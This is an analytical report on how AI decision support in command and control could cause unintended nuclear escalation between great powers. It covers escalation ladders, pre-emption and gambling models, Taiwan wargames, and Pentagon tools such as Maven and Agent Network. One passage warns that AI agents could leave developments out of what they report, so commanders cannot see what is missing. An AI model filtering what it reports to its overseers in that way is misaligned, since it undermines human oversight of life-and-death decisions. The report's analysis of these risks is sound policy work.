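# How AI in command and control could drive uncontrolled escalation in a war between great powers

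## What vertical escalation is and where AI enters command and control

Vertical escalation is a rise in the intensity of a conflict, as fighting moves to heavier weapons or more sensitive targets. Between nuclear-armed states, it can end in nuclear threats and nuclear use. Command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems through which commanders learn what is happening, decide, and give orders. Armed forces are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to command and control, using software that sifts sensor data, forecasts an opponent's moves and proposes responses. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their nuclear weapons while investing in military AI, according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The worry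 is that such software could start or speed up *uncontrolled escalation*, meaning a rise in intensity that leaders did not choose, did not foresee or cannot stop.

### What counts as escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues at RAND, 2008) defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Most later work borrows this definition, under which dropping more bombs is not escalation unless it crosses such a threshold. In the war against Japan, American submarines gradually crippled the Japanese economy without any single sinking crossing one. Both governments saw the atomic bombing of Hiroshima as crossing a threshold, even though the first firebombing of Tokyo five months earlier had killed more people.

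Thresholds are therefore matters of perception, and the two sides can perceive them differently. During NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against one air-defence target because the missiles suited the target. Serb leaders, who had not faced cruise missiles in that war before, saw the strike as a major escalation.

Strategists distinguish between *vertical* escalation, which means attacking the same enemy more heavily in the same war, and *horizontal* escalation, which means widening the war to a country that was not fighting in it. The United States escalated vertically when it sent B-52 strategic bombers against Hanoi in December 1972. Iraq tried to escalate horizontally when it fired ballistic missiles at Israel in 1991. Many acts, such as an attack on satellites, are both, so the labels describe a step better than they explain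 it. This report focuses on vertical escalation because escalation to nuclear use is vertical.

### Kahn's ladder and the firebreak

The usual picture of vertical escalation is a ladder. Herman Kahn, an American physicist turned nuclear strategist, drew the best-known version in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. It has 44 rungs, from a crisis that is mostly show to what Kahn called "spasm" war, in which each side fires everything. *Concepts and Models of Escalation* (Davis and Stan, 1984) reprints the full ladder, including its seven groups of rungs and the six thresholds between them.

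| Rungs | Kahn's name for the group | A rung in the group | Threshold above the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | Solemn and formal declarations | Don't rock the boat |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Show of force | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Large conventional war | No nuclear use |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Local nuclear war | Central sanctuary (the superpowers' own territory) |
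| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Demonstration attack on the enemy's homeland | Central war |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | Unmodified counterforce attack | City targeting |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Spasm or insensate war | none |

Kahn wanted people to stop assuming that any nuclear war would go straight to the top of the ladder. He thought a state could stop partway or climb back down. Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*, a 2023 account of the idea and its critics, points out that the first nuclear explosion oddly comes at rung 15, "barely nuclear war", well below the no-nuclear-use line. Kahn supposed that both governments might agree to treat a single detonation as an accident.

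*Counterforce* attacks are meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces or the systems that direct them, such as missile silos, mobile launchers, submarines and command posts. The weapons used need not be nuclear. A state has *second-strike capability* if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate. Such a state can wait out an alarm without losing its ability to respond, and its opponent gains little by striking first. Effective counterforce weapons make waiting riskier and striking first more attractive.

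The line between rungs 20 and 21, which separates conventional from nuclear weapons, is the most important example of a *firebreak*. Strategists borrowed the word from forestry, where it means a strip of land cleared to stop a fire from spreading, and use it for a widely recognised line between levels of violence. *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), an American research group, traces the idea to an early judgement by the strategist Bernard Brodie that armed forces now existed mainly to avert wars. States could still win something with conventional arms, but not with nuclear arms, especially once the Soviet Union had reached rough parity. CSBA's presentation *Nuclear-Conventional "Firebreaks"* (2013) calls a firebreak "wide" if leaders are highly reluctant to cross it. Although Kahn was cheerful about limited nuclear war, he thought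 it imprudent to cross the line for convenience. He explains, in a passage reprinted in a Hudson Institute collection of his writings, that nobody can restore a broken custom by legislation.

The two sides may also put the firebreak in different places. *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (2021) distinguishes a means-based logic, in which the line runs between types of weapon, from an effects-based one, in which it depends on what a strike does. A conventional missile strike on the enemy's homeland stays below the first line however much it destroys, but it may cross the second.

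This is also the ladder's worst weakness. Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025) observe in *Understanding Escalation* that the ladder works as a guide only if both sides see the same rungs, put them in the same order and agree on which rung they are standing. Kahn recognised the problem and drew a separate hypothetical ladder for the Soviet Union. Davis and Stan give the example of chemical weapons on the battlefield, which Western leaders would have seen as a grave step but Soviet planners appeared to treat as closer to a question of tactics. A war over Taiwan would raise similar questions today, such as whether Chinese leaders would find American air strikes on the mainland coast more or less escalatory than attacks on Chinese satellites. Mazarr and colleagues doubt that analysts can answer such questions with much confidence.

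Davis and Stan add that the ladder gives no sense of tempo and suggests that wars escalate one rung at a time, when a real war might skip a dozen. Morgan and colleagues object that "you cannot fall up a ladder". Climbing a ladder takes effort and intent, but escalation often happens without either. They prefer the image of people picking their way down a treacherous mountainside, with the most extreme violence at the bottom.

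### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

If people can slip, it matters how. Morgan and colleagues separate three mechanisms.

In *deliberate escalation*, the ordinary kind, a state knowingly crosses a threshold because it hopes to win, avoid losing, or send a message. Germany's use of poison gas to break the trench deadlock in the First World War is a standard example.

*Inadvertent escalation* happens when one side acts deliberately but doesn't realise that the other will see the act as crossing a line. In late 1950 United Nations forces under American command drove north through Korea. Washington considered whether China would intervene and decided it would not. Beijing had tried to signal that it would fight, but too subtly, and did not know that the message had failed. China's entry prolonged the war by two years. Chinese records later suggested that the threshold was the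 38th parallel, the old dividing line between the two Koreas, which American commanders had crossed without knowing what it meant to Beijing. Historians had long thought that the trigger was the approach to the Yalu River, far to the north on the Chinese border.

*Accidental escalation* begins with an act nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction, a navigation error or an unauthorised attack. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities through the winter.

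Each mechanism of escalation needs its own remedy. Threats can deter a deliberate step, but not an inadvertent one, because the government taking it does not know that it has a choice to make. That government needs information. Training, reliable equipment and clear rules of engagement help prevent accidents. These remedies can conflict, since the measures a state takes to deter an enemy may raise the odds of an accident.

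Inadvertent and accidental escalation, which Mazarr and colleagues group together as unplanned, both count as uncontrolled. Deliberate escalation also counts when it sets off an exchange that the side that escalated can no longer stop, but recklessness or brutality alone does not make it uncontrolled.

Escalation can also be deliberate but based on a false report. In August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin fought for hours against a North Vietnamese attack that never took place. The United States responded with deliberate air strikes, and within days Congress had authorised the president to use force in Vietnam. Morgan and colleagues note that escalating on a false report resembles accidental escalation in some ways. It counts as uncontrolled whenever leaders would have held back had they known the facts. AI bears most directly on this kind of escalation, because its main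 use in command and control is to inform leaders about what is happening.

### One decision, from sensor to order

Suppose two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war at sea, and one of them launches a missile from its coast. The other side's headquarters must then go through seven steps, and AI can be used in each.

1. **Detect.** A satellite registers the heat of the launch. Software can pick a faint signal out of clutter faster than an analyst can.
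2. **Identify.** Analysts work out what the missile is and where it will land. A program can match the track against known types. The warhead is harder, since some launchers, Russia's Iskander among them, fire missiles that may carry either a conventional or a nuclear one.
3. **Assess intent.** The launch could be a mistake, a warning, or the start of an attack on the command system itself. AI can forecast the opponent's next move from past behaviour, but no sensor measures a purpose.
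4. **Generate options.** The staff can propose to intercept, to hit the launcher, to disperse their own forces or to wait. AI can draft such options, simulate them and rank them.
5. **Choose.** The commander picks one. Even where software has no authority at this step, it affects the choice through which options reach the screen, in what order and in what words.
6. **Transmit.** Headquarters turns the choice into orders for particular units. AI can match weapons to targets and route messages around a damaged network. Autonomy also lets a drone carry on after jamming has cut its link.
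7. **Judge the result.** Did the strike destroy the launcher, and how is the enemy reacting? AI can compare images from before and after. The answer becomes evidence for the next round, so a mistake here travels back to the first step.

SIPRI sorts decision-support software by function. *Descriptive* systems organise data into a picture of the situation, which covers the detecting, identifying and judging of results in this chain. *Predictive* systems anticipate events, and *prescriptive* systems recommend what to do. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect AI to be much worse at predicting what a country means by firing a ballistic missile than at predicting where the missile will land, which follows from physics.

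Speed at the early steps could lower or raise the risk of escalation. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the policy institute Chatham House, Messmer (2025) argues that quicker pattern recognition in early-warning systems might give leaders more time to think and de-escalate. But the same systems might report an attack that is not happening.

Armed forces can use AI in nuclear command and control (the systems that warn of nuclear attack and carry nuclear orders), in the vehicles that deliver warheads, or only in conventional forces. SIPRI's paper concentrates on conventional forces. AI used there can still affect nuclear risk, because conventional and nuclear forces often share satellites, communications and missiles. Strategists call this sharing *entanglement*.

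### Decision support, autonomous weapons and automated launch

Public debate often conflates three different kinds of system. A *decision-support system* combines data, identifies targets, makes forecasts or recommends actions, while a person keeps formal authority to decide. It can do most of the work in the first four steps of the chain above, after which a person decides. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision, so it makes the choice at step five itself, within any limits its operators set. An *automated nuclear launch system* would send the order to fire nuclear weapons when preset conditions were met, with no leader deciding at that moment.

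The last of these frightens people most, and governments have found it the easiest to renounce. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and just over half of the nuclear-armed states have stated that humans will keep control of them. But these pledges cover only the fifth step, and only for nuclear weapons. A leader could honour them and still rely on AI to warn of an attack, interpret the enemy's intent and list the options. According to Messmer, militaries were using AI mainly for this kind of decision support in mid-2025.

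Three standard terms describe human control over a weapon such as an air-defence battery. With a human *in the loop*, the battery fires only after an operator approves each engagement. With a human *on the loop*, it fires by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With humans *out of the loop*, it fires by itself and nobody can intervene.

These terms describe a person's place in the decision process, but not whether that person has the time, information or confidence to disagree with the machine. In 2003, American Patriot batteries with human operators in the loop shot down several friendly aircraft. A commander who uses a decision-support system is in the loop by definition, but may be choosing among options that software generated in response to a threat that software identified. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that AI affects nuclear risk less by removing people from decisions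 than by undermining the conditions they need to exercise judgement.

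## Why high stakes make escalation harder to stop

A false alarm is more dangerous in a war than in peacetime, and most dangerous to a side that is losing. A leader who waits out a false alarm in peacetime will still be at peace afterward, but one who does so in the last weeks of a failing campaign will still lose the war. If defeat looks almost as bad as nuclear war, the leader has little reason to wait, and a modest error about the enemy's intentions can lead them to escalate. A simple model shows how large the effect could be.

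### Striking first out of fear

Suppose a leader is losing a conventional war to a nuclear-armed opponent and must either strike first with nuclear weapons or wait. Let *D* be the harm from losing the conventional war, *F* the harm from a nuclear war the leader starts, *S* the harm from one the opponent starts, and *p* the probability that the opponent is about to strike. *S* is larger than *F* because striking first destroys some of the opponent's weapons before they can be fired. *F* is larger than *D* because otherwise the leader would start a nuclear war even without fearing an attack.

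Striking first costs *F*. Waiting costs *S* if the attack comes and *D* if it doesn't, which averages out at *pS* + (1 − *p*)*D*. Striking first looks better whenever

*p* > (*F* − *D*) / (*S* − *D*)

The right-hand side is the *pre-emption threshold*, the probability of attack above which this leader prefers to strike first. If *F* = 60 and *S* = 100, on a scale where only relative values matter, the threshold falls quickly as defeat becomes worse.

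| Cost of defeat (*D*) | Pre-emption threshold | Expected cost of waiting if *p* = 0.10 | Expected cost of waiting if *p* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 10 | 35 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 37 | 54.5 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 55 | 67.5 |

Striking first carries a loss of 60 in every row. If an AI system misreads an exercise as preparation for a launch and the leader's estimate of *p* rises from 0.10 to 0.35, waiting still has the lower expected loss when *D* is 0 or 30. When *D* is 50, the same error makes striking first the option with the lower expected loss, and the leader starts a nuclear war.

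Rewriting the inequality as odds shows why. Striking looks better when *p*/(1 − *p*) exceeds (*F* − *D*)/(*S* − *F*). The top of that fraction is the penalty for striking when no attack was coming, and the bottom is the penalty for holding back when one was. As *D* rises through the table, the penalty for a mistaken strike falls from 60 to 30 to 10, while the penalty for mistakenly holding back stays at 40. The economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling (1980) gives a ratio of the same form in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960.

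A losing war makes a first strike tempting only if shooting first also offers a real advantage. If both sides have a secure second-strike capability, going first saves almost nothing, so *F* is close to *S*. With *F* = 95 and *D* = 50, the threshold is 0.90, and a false reading of *p* = 0.35 is too low to trigger a strike. AI could raise *p* by supplying false evidence of attack, and it could widen the gap between *F* and *S* by helping conventional weapons find nuclear forces.

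The model simplifies by treating defeat as certain if the leader waits. If defeat is not certain, *D* should be the expected loss from fighting on, so an even chance of a defeat with a loss of 60 gives *D* = 30. *D* is then an estimate too, and a leader who wrongly thinks the war is going badly will have too low a threshold. The model also offers only two choices, but real leaders can disperse their forces, telephone the enemy or propose a ceasefire. If the leader could get a settlement with a loss of 20 instead of a defeat with a loss of 50, the threshold would rise from 0.20 to 0.50.

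Leaders do not simply minimise expected losses. Some might refuse to start a nuclear war at any odds, while others might escalate without expecting to gain much by it. *The Coming Storm*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes crisis simulations based on the war in Ukraine. Most participants felt drawn to escalate once a wider war seemed close, although they had limited hopes of ending up better off. Leaders also have to decide whether to escalate more than once. Waiting an hour may bring better evidence, which is a reason to wait, but a war of several weeks gives false alarms many chances to occur.

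The weakest assumption is that *p* stays constant while the leader deliberates, because *p* depends on what the opponent fears, and the opponent is considering the same question.

### Reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether small suspicions between two rational players could multiply until they fought a war that neither wanted. He gave the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder may suspect that the burglar thinks this, and so on.

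In Schelling's simplest model, the two players' fears of attack do not multiply; they either change nothing or make war certain. Each player has a known chance of attacking out of madness or by mistake. A player scores 1 if nobody attacks, 0 if both do, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack and −0.5 for suffering one. If the chance of an irrational attack is 0.2 on each side, both hold fire, even when each takes the other's fear into account. If one player's chance rises to 0.8, the other strikes in self-defence, and the first player, foreseeing this, strikes too.

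This is dangerous when one side is winning a war, because the more desperate side's threshold determines when both sides are ready to strike. Suppose the winner has a pre-emption threshold of 0.60 and the loser has one of 0.20. If the winner learns that the loser now puts the chance of attack at 0.35, it can infer that the loser has decided to strike, so its own *p* rises close to 1. The winner had good reason to wait, but it now has good reason to strike first.

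Schelling described how fear can grow by degrees through warning systems. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and for a given amount of money, making one mistake rarer makes the other more common. A government that grows more afraid will require less evidence before it retaliates, which makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to start a war over a false alarm. Its opponent sees the higher risk of a mistaken attack and lowers its own standard of evidence, which frightens the first government further. The danger may level off or keep growing.

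Both governments would be safer if their warning systems were less easily triggered. Schelling calculated that if the two are equally likely to attack on purpose and must have identical systems, their best agreement is to have no warning system. They would struggle to enforce any such agreement, because it would depend on how much evidence each government will demand in a future emergency, which no inspector can see.

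### Gambling to avoid defeat

A leader may also use nuclear weapons for reasons other than fear of an attack. A state whose invasion is failing might fire a few at military targets, hoping to shock the other side into a ceasefire. Scholars call this "gambling for resurrection."

Say that limited nuclear use averts defeat with probability *s* and brings on a catastrophe costing *L* with probability *r*. Otherwise it changes nothing and defeat follows anyway. The gamble then has an expected cost of *rL* + (1 − *r* − *s*)*D*, against a certain *D* for doing nothing, and it looks worthwhile when

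*r*/*s* < *D* / (*L* − *D*)

With *L* = 100 and *s* = 0.4, a leader who counts defeat as a loss of 20 will accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 0.10. If defeat is a loss of 50, the tolerable risk rises to 0.40, the same as the chance of success. These figures somewhat overstate the tolerable risks because they assume that success involves no losses. If even a successful strike brings a loss of 10, from deaths and the world's reaction, the tolerable risks drop to 0.05 and 0.32.

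Nobody has good grounds for estimating *r* or *s*, because no two nuclear powers have ever fought a limited nuclear war. An adviser, human or AI, could therefore change the decision by making rescue seem more likely or catastrophe less likely, without any new facts about the enemy. Governments still plan for limited nuclear use. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a deterrence conference that the United States would concentrate on "rationally employable, limited options" for managing nuclear escalation in great-power wars, according to Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

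### The threat that leaves something to chance

A government can also exploit the danger of nuclear war without firing a nuclear weapon. Schelling argued that a threat of mutual suicide is hard to believe. If one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other will ignore the threat. Rocking the boat is more persuasive, because it might tip over even if neither of them wants it to. A state can likewise take steps that *may* lead to general war, with the outcome partly beyond its control. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

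Schelling therefore pictures brinkmanship as two adversaries roped together on a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery towards the bottom. Neither knows quite how much risk the next step adds. On the cliff edge that people usually imagine, a person could stand safely and decide whether to jump.

Escalation depends partly on chance because of how governments make decisions. In a crisis, the decision may depend on who is in the room, which studies the staff have finished, or what an officer does with delegated authority. Information may be false, and messages may get lost. Calm leaders can reduce these risks but not eliminate them. Limited war therefore hurts the enemy both through the damage it does and by raising the risk of a larger war. Schelling concluded that a losing side's best strategy may be to keep the risk of all-out war moderate but above zero, because an enemy who feels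 perfectly safe has no reason to settle.

So governments may create some of the risk of uncontrolled escalation on purpose. The risk also accumulates. If each new step carries a one-in-twenty chance of general war, ten steps together carry a chance of about 40 per cent. Schelling notes that getting through the early steps proves little about the danger, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not prove the game safe.

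### Unequal stakes over Taiwan

In such a contest, the side willing to accept more risk has the advantage, and the gambling inequality suggests that this is the side with more to lose from defeat. In the example above, a leader who would lose 50 from defeat tolerates four times as much risk as one who would lose 20.

Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham (2024) point out in *Confronting Armageddon* that a failed invasion of Taiwan could endanger the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power. An American withdrawal from the war would weaken Washington's alliances and might lead other countries to build nuclear weapons, but it would probably not threaten the American form of government. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, but the Pentagon's 2023 report on Chinese military power judged that Beijing would probably consider using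 them if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the party's survival.

If both governments read the stakes this way, the one with less to lose should give way early, and the crisis might end quickly. But neither can see the other's *D*, so they may read the stakes differently. Beijing might expect Washington to back down over Taiwan, which is not a treaty ally, while Washington believes its credibility in Japan, South Korea and Europe is at stake and has raised its own stakes by saying so publicly. Each side then keeps adding risk because it believes the other is about to stop. Specialists are also unsure how much Beijing has at stake. Some China experts in the CSIS games thought the party would gamble to protect itself. Others thought it was secure enough to absorb a failed invasion and perhaps try again later.

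### Fifteen wargames of a Taiwan war

*Confronting Armageddon* reports on a wargame that CSIS ran 15 times with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Earlier exercises on the same question had run only once or twice, so this series comes the closest to testing the model.

The game begins with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. Its 85 participants played the American, Chinese and Japanese theatre commanders, and about a third were senior officers, scholars or former officials. Each turn covered three and a half days, and probability tables determined the results of combat. The designers varied how freely American forces could strike the Chinese mainland and whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons. Players could not order a nuclear strike, but they could recommend one to their national leaders, who were played by the control team. The control team approved every such request,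 which the players did not know it would do.

In eight of the 15 games, a team used nuclear weapons to cause physical destruction. In two more, the only nuclear use was a high-altitude burst, which cripples electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. In all eight games with destructive strikes, the team that struck first believed it was losing. In seven of them, that was a China team whose troops on Taiwan were running out of supplies because the invasion fleet had taken heavy losses.

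The eighth was an American team. In a typical first week the United States and Japan lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships, and this team concluded it was heading for defeat. On the eighth day it fired more than a thousand warheads at China's nuclear forces. The team had misjudged *D*, since the referees thought the war was going normally and that American forces would have recovered without nuclear weapons.

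Fear of defeat did not always lead to nuclear use. China teams faced a crisis of this kind in 12 games. In five of those games they made no destructive nuclear strike, though in one of the five they set off an electromagnetic pulse. Two China teams also set off a pulse at the start, before anything had gone wrong.

The seven Chinese gambles allow a rough check on the arithmetic. Three ended with a ceasefire that left China holding an enclave on Taiwan. Three ended in a general nuclear exchange that would have killed hundreds of millions. In the seventh, American tactical nuclear weapons wrecked the Chinese force on the island, and China settled for a promise that Taiwan would not seek independence. Rescue and catastrophe were therefore equally common. When their probabilities, *s* and *r*, are equal, the gamble makes sense only if defeat is more than half as bad as catastrophe. Cancian and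 colleagues consider the nuclear exchange orders of magnitude worse than a failed invasion, for China's leaders as well as its people. If defeat is a hundredth as bad, a leader with *s* = 0.4 should refuse any risk of catastrophe above 0.4 per cent.

By that standard, the teams made a terrible bet. They may have valued the regime's survival almost as highly as the country's, but they are at least as likely to have underestimated *r*. Seven games are far too few to estimate a probability, and the players faced no real deaths. Still, nuclear use often surprised the team that started it. In one game, a China team fired 19 low-yield nuclear weapons at Taiwanese troops and set off an electromagnetic pulse over the Pacific, and the Americans accepted a Chinese enclave. In another, a China team destroyed an American carrier group with about 50 nuclear weapons. The Americans responded with conventional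 strikes on China's early-warning systems and then ignored a 24-hour ultimatum, after which each side attacked the other's cities.

The games give much less support to the idea that fear leads a side to strike first. American forces sank Chinese ballistic-missile submarines and destroyed nuclear warheads during attacks on conventional missiles, and in one game they deliberately tried to destroy every nuclear launcher they could reach. No China team responded with nuclear weapons, because each judged that enough of its forces would survive to retaliate. The model predicts this restraint when *F* is close to *S*. But the losses were modest, and Cancian and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones might produce different results.

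How often players used nuclear weapons is not a guide to how often governments would. The control team approved every request to use them, so the design left out the people most likely to refuse. The rules for conventional combat tended to give China early success followed by setbacks, so most China teams were bound to face defeat eventually. Only about a quarter of the China players were experts on the country, and several of those experts thought Beijing would find a nuclear attack on fellow Chinese in Taiwan abhorrent.

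Other exercises only partly agree with the CSIS games. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) held two, and China did not use nuclear weapons early in either. In one, however, the China team responded to American attacks on the mainland by hitting Guam with a low-yield nuclear weapon. Such attacks never led to nuclear use in the CSIS games. The Heritage Foundation (2026) found strong pressure to use nuclear weapons within the region, especially on the American-led side, but concluded that such a war could stay below a large strategic exchange. It based this on a single exercise whose scenario introduced nuclear escalation by design, whereas three of the 15 CSIS games ended in a general nuclear exchange.

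### The argument that nuclear stakes make leaders cautious

Many scholars of deterrence would say that the model gets the main effect of high stakes backwards. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make leaders careful because the stakes are so high. In his view, conventional war tempts governments because they can miscalculate and hope to win, but nuclear war leaves little room for hope because each side can easily work out what the other could do to it. Waltz wrote in 1988 that the "probability of major war among states having nuclear weapons approaches zero" (quoted in Zatsepina, 2026, *Waltzing into uncertainty*).

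In the model's terms, Waltz thinks that *F*, *S* and *L* are far larger than any possible *D*. If so, and if both sides have secure forces, the pre-emption threshold is close to 1 and the tolerable risk in a gamble is close to 0. The record so far supports his view. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, including Russia in Ukraine, despite heavy Russian losses and open hostility between Moscow and NATO. India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025, with Indian air strikes deep inside Pakistan, and then stopped.

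These cases don't show what happens when a nuclear power is about to lose a major war to another, because that has not yet happened. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and the fighting between India and Pakistan ended before either faced a defeat that its government might not survive. In *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, Matthew Cancian (2025) writes that Russia seemed close to nuclear use in October 2022, when it was suffering dramatic defeats on the battlefield. Russia's restraint supports Waltz's view, but the fear of nuclear use rose when the war was going badly for Russia, which fits the model's warning about *D*.

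In the CSIS games, the threat of greater destruction did not make players more careful past a certain point. China teams that chose nuclear use knew that the United States could devastate their country, and whether it might reply with 300 warheads or 1,000 made no difference to them. Confidence that nuclear weapons will keep a war limited might even encourage a state to start one, because the less likely nuclear war seems, the safer it may feel to start a conventional war. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox.

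In her reply, Zatsepina accepts that deterrence has worked tolerably well and says that, to keep working, it needs leaders to have enough time to think, a roughly accurate picture of events, and forces that do only what they order. She argues that AI in nuclear decision-making threatens these conditions because it shortens the time available, is hard to question, and may be biased by limited or misleading data. She acknowledges that AI could also improve detection and help leaders understand an adversary, but thinks these benefits require transparency and trust that rival powers seldom have. Her argument is conceptual and is not based on evidence about how any nuclear state's AI performs.

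The logic still holds, because a cautious leader has to act on estimates of *p*, *r* and *s*. In the table's last row, a leader who believes that *p* is 0.35 strikes first because waiting looks more dangerous. When forces are vulnerable and the war is going badly, caution does not protect a leader from acting on a false estimate.

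## What AI does in American, Chinese and Russian command systems today

A leader deciding whether to escalate relies on estimates of how the war is going and what the enemy will do next. In the American armed forces, a growing share of the information behind such estimates passes through the Maven Smart System, a single piece of software. By March 2026 every combatant command (the large headquarters that run American operations by region or function) was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). American officials and contractors have described Maven in some detail, but China and Russia disclose much less about their own systems, so it is hard to judge who is ahead.

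### How a target moves through Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to analyse drone video with software, because the armed forces were recording more footage than their analysts could view. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the resulting product as a live map that combines data including drone video, satellite and ground radar, intercepted signals, written reports, and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. The version used by Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the project's first director, estimates that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

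The Pentagon's public demonstrations show how a user gets from a picture to a strike.

| Step | What the software does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and identify | Image-recognition models put a yellow box and a label on possible targets | Checks the label and turns the object into a target with a few clicks |
| Generate options | An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike | Compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel |
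| Choose and transmit | Passes on the order | Picks a weapon and orders the strike |
| Judge the result | Displays new images of the target | Watches the effect |

These demonstrations leave out one step in the chain from sensor to order, which is assessing the enemy's intent. In the middle of a war this often matters little, since a tank is a target whatever its crew intends, but it matters a great deal if the target is a missile launcher whose destruction the enemy would see as an escalation. Data on time, distance and fuel help users judge whether a strike will work, but they have to judge for themselves how the enemy will interpret it.

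The best public measure of Maven's effect comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. Using Maven, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people and which many regard as the most efficient in American history. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that analyses satellite imagery, said that in another exercise one cell cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes. He added that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour (Breaking Defense, 2025), or one every 3.6 seconds.

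These figures measure speed and staffing. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without losing rigour or judgement, but its evidence is about speed. An exercise is also a less demanding test than a war against an opponent that can jam radars and attack satellites.

### Language models and software agents

Maven also includes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. They can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time. The demonstrations leave out the work of interpreting intent, where errors can be harder to catch than a mislabelled lorry. An analyst can check the lorry against a second photograph, but a mistaken account of the enemy's purpose may look plausible until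 the enemy acts.

Users reach the models through Palantir software. One tool answers questions about documents a user uploads, and another lets staff set up assistants that can access their organisation's data. In a Palantir demonstration from 2023, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives several proposed courses of action and picks one to pursue in the same window. The company was illustrating planned features, but Batir's account suggests that Maven now does something similar.

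Until 2026 the language model in Maven was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. It summarised information and had no connection to weapons, according to an expert quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Early that year Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge in California blocked the label in August, MeriTalk reported. But in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

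The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to a BBC story that 정 (2026) relayed in Korean in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had said that models from OpenAI and Google were going onto classified networks, but this does not establish which of them Maven now uses. *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (The Star, 2026) reported that Palantir had built some of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude and would have to rebuild parts of its software. Analysts also have to relearn how to use the system, because what they learned about one model's typical mistakes may not apply to the next.

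In 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. The network uses *agents*, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf and, unlike a chatbot, can work without waiting for an analyst's question. They continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The department states that the network does not select or strike targets by itself, and promises to test it throughout development and fielding.

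If an agent passes over a development, it may never reach the commander as an option, and the commander cannot easily notice that it is missing. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* quotes a department security official who says that offices across the department are enthusiastically building agents and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. The official does not work on Agent Network, so the warning is about the department's agents in general.

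### From experiment to standing programme

About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference that the number had passed 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He linked the growth to the war with Iran. Officials say Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of that war. A former senior defence official told reporters that people who watched a Pentagon demonstration wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

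The number of people using Maven is a weak guide to its influence on combat decisions, because many users may never handle a target. The Pentagon also uses Maven for logistics, readiness and budgets, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), an article about the department's AI chief. But Stanley also said Maven was expanding into modelling, simulation and tracking where forces are, which would bring it closer to planning whole campaigns.

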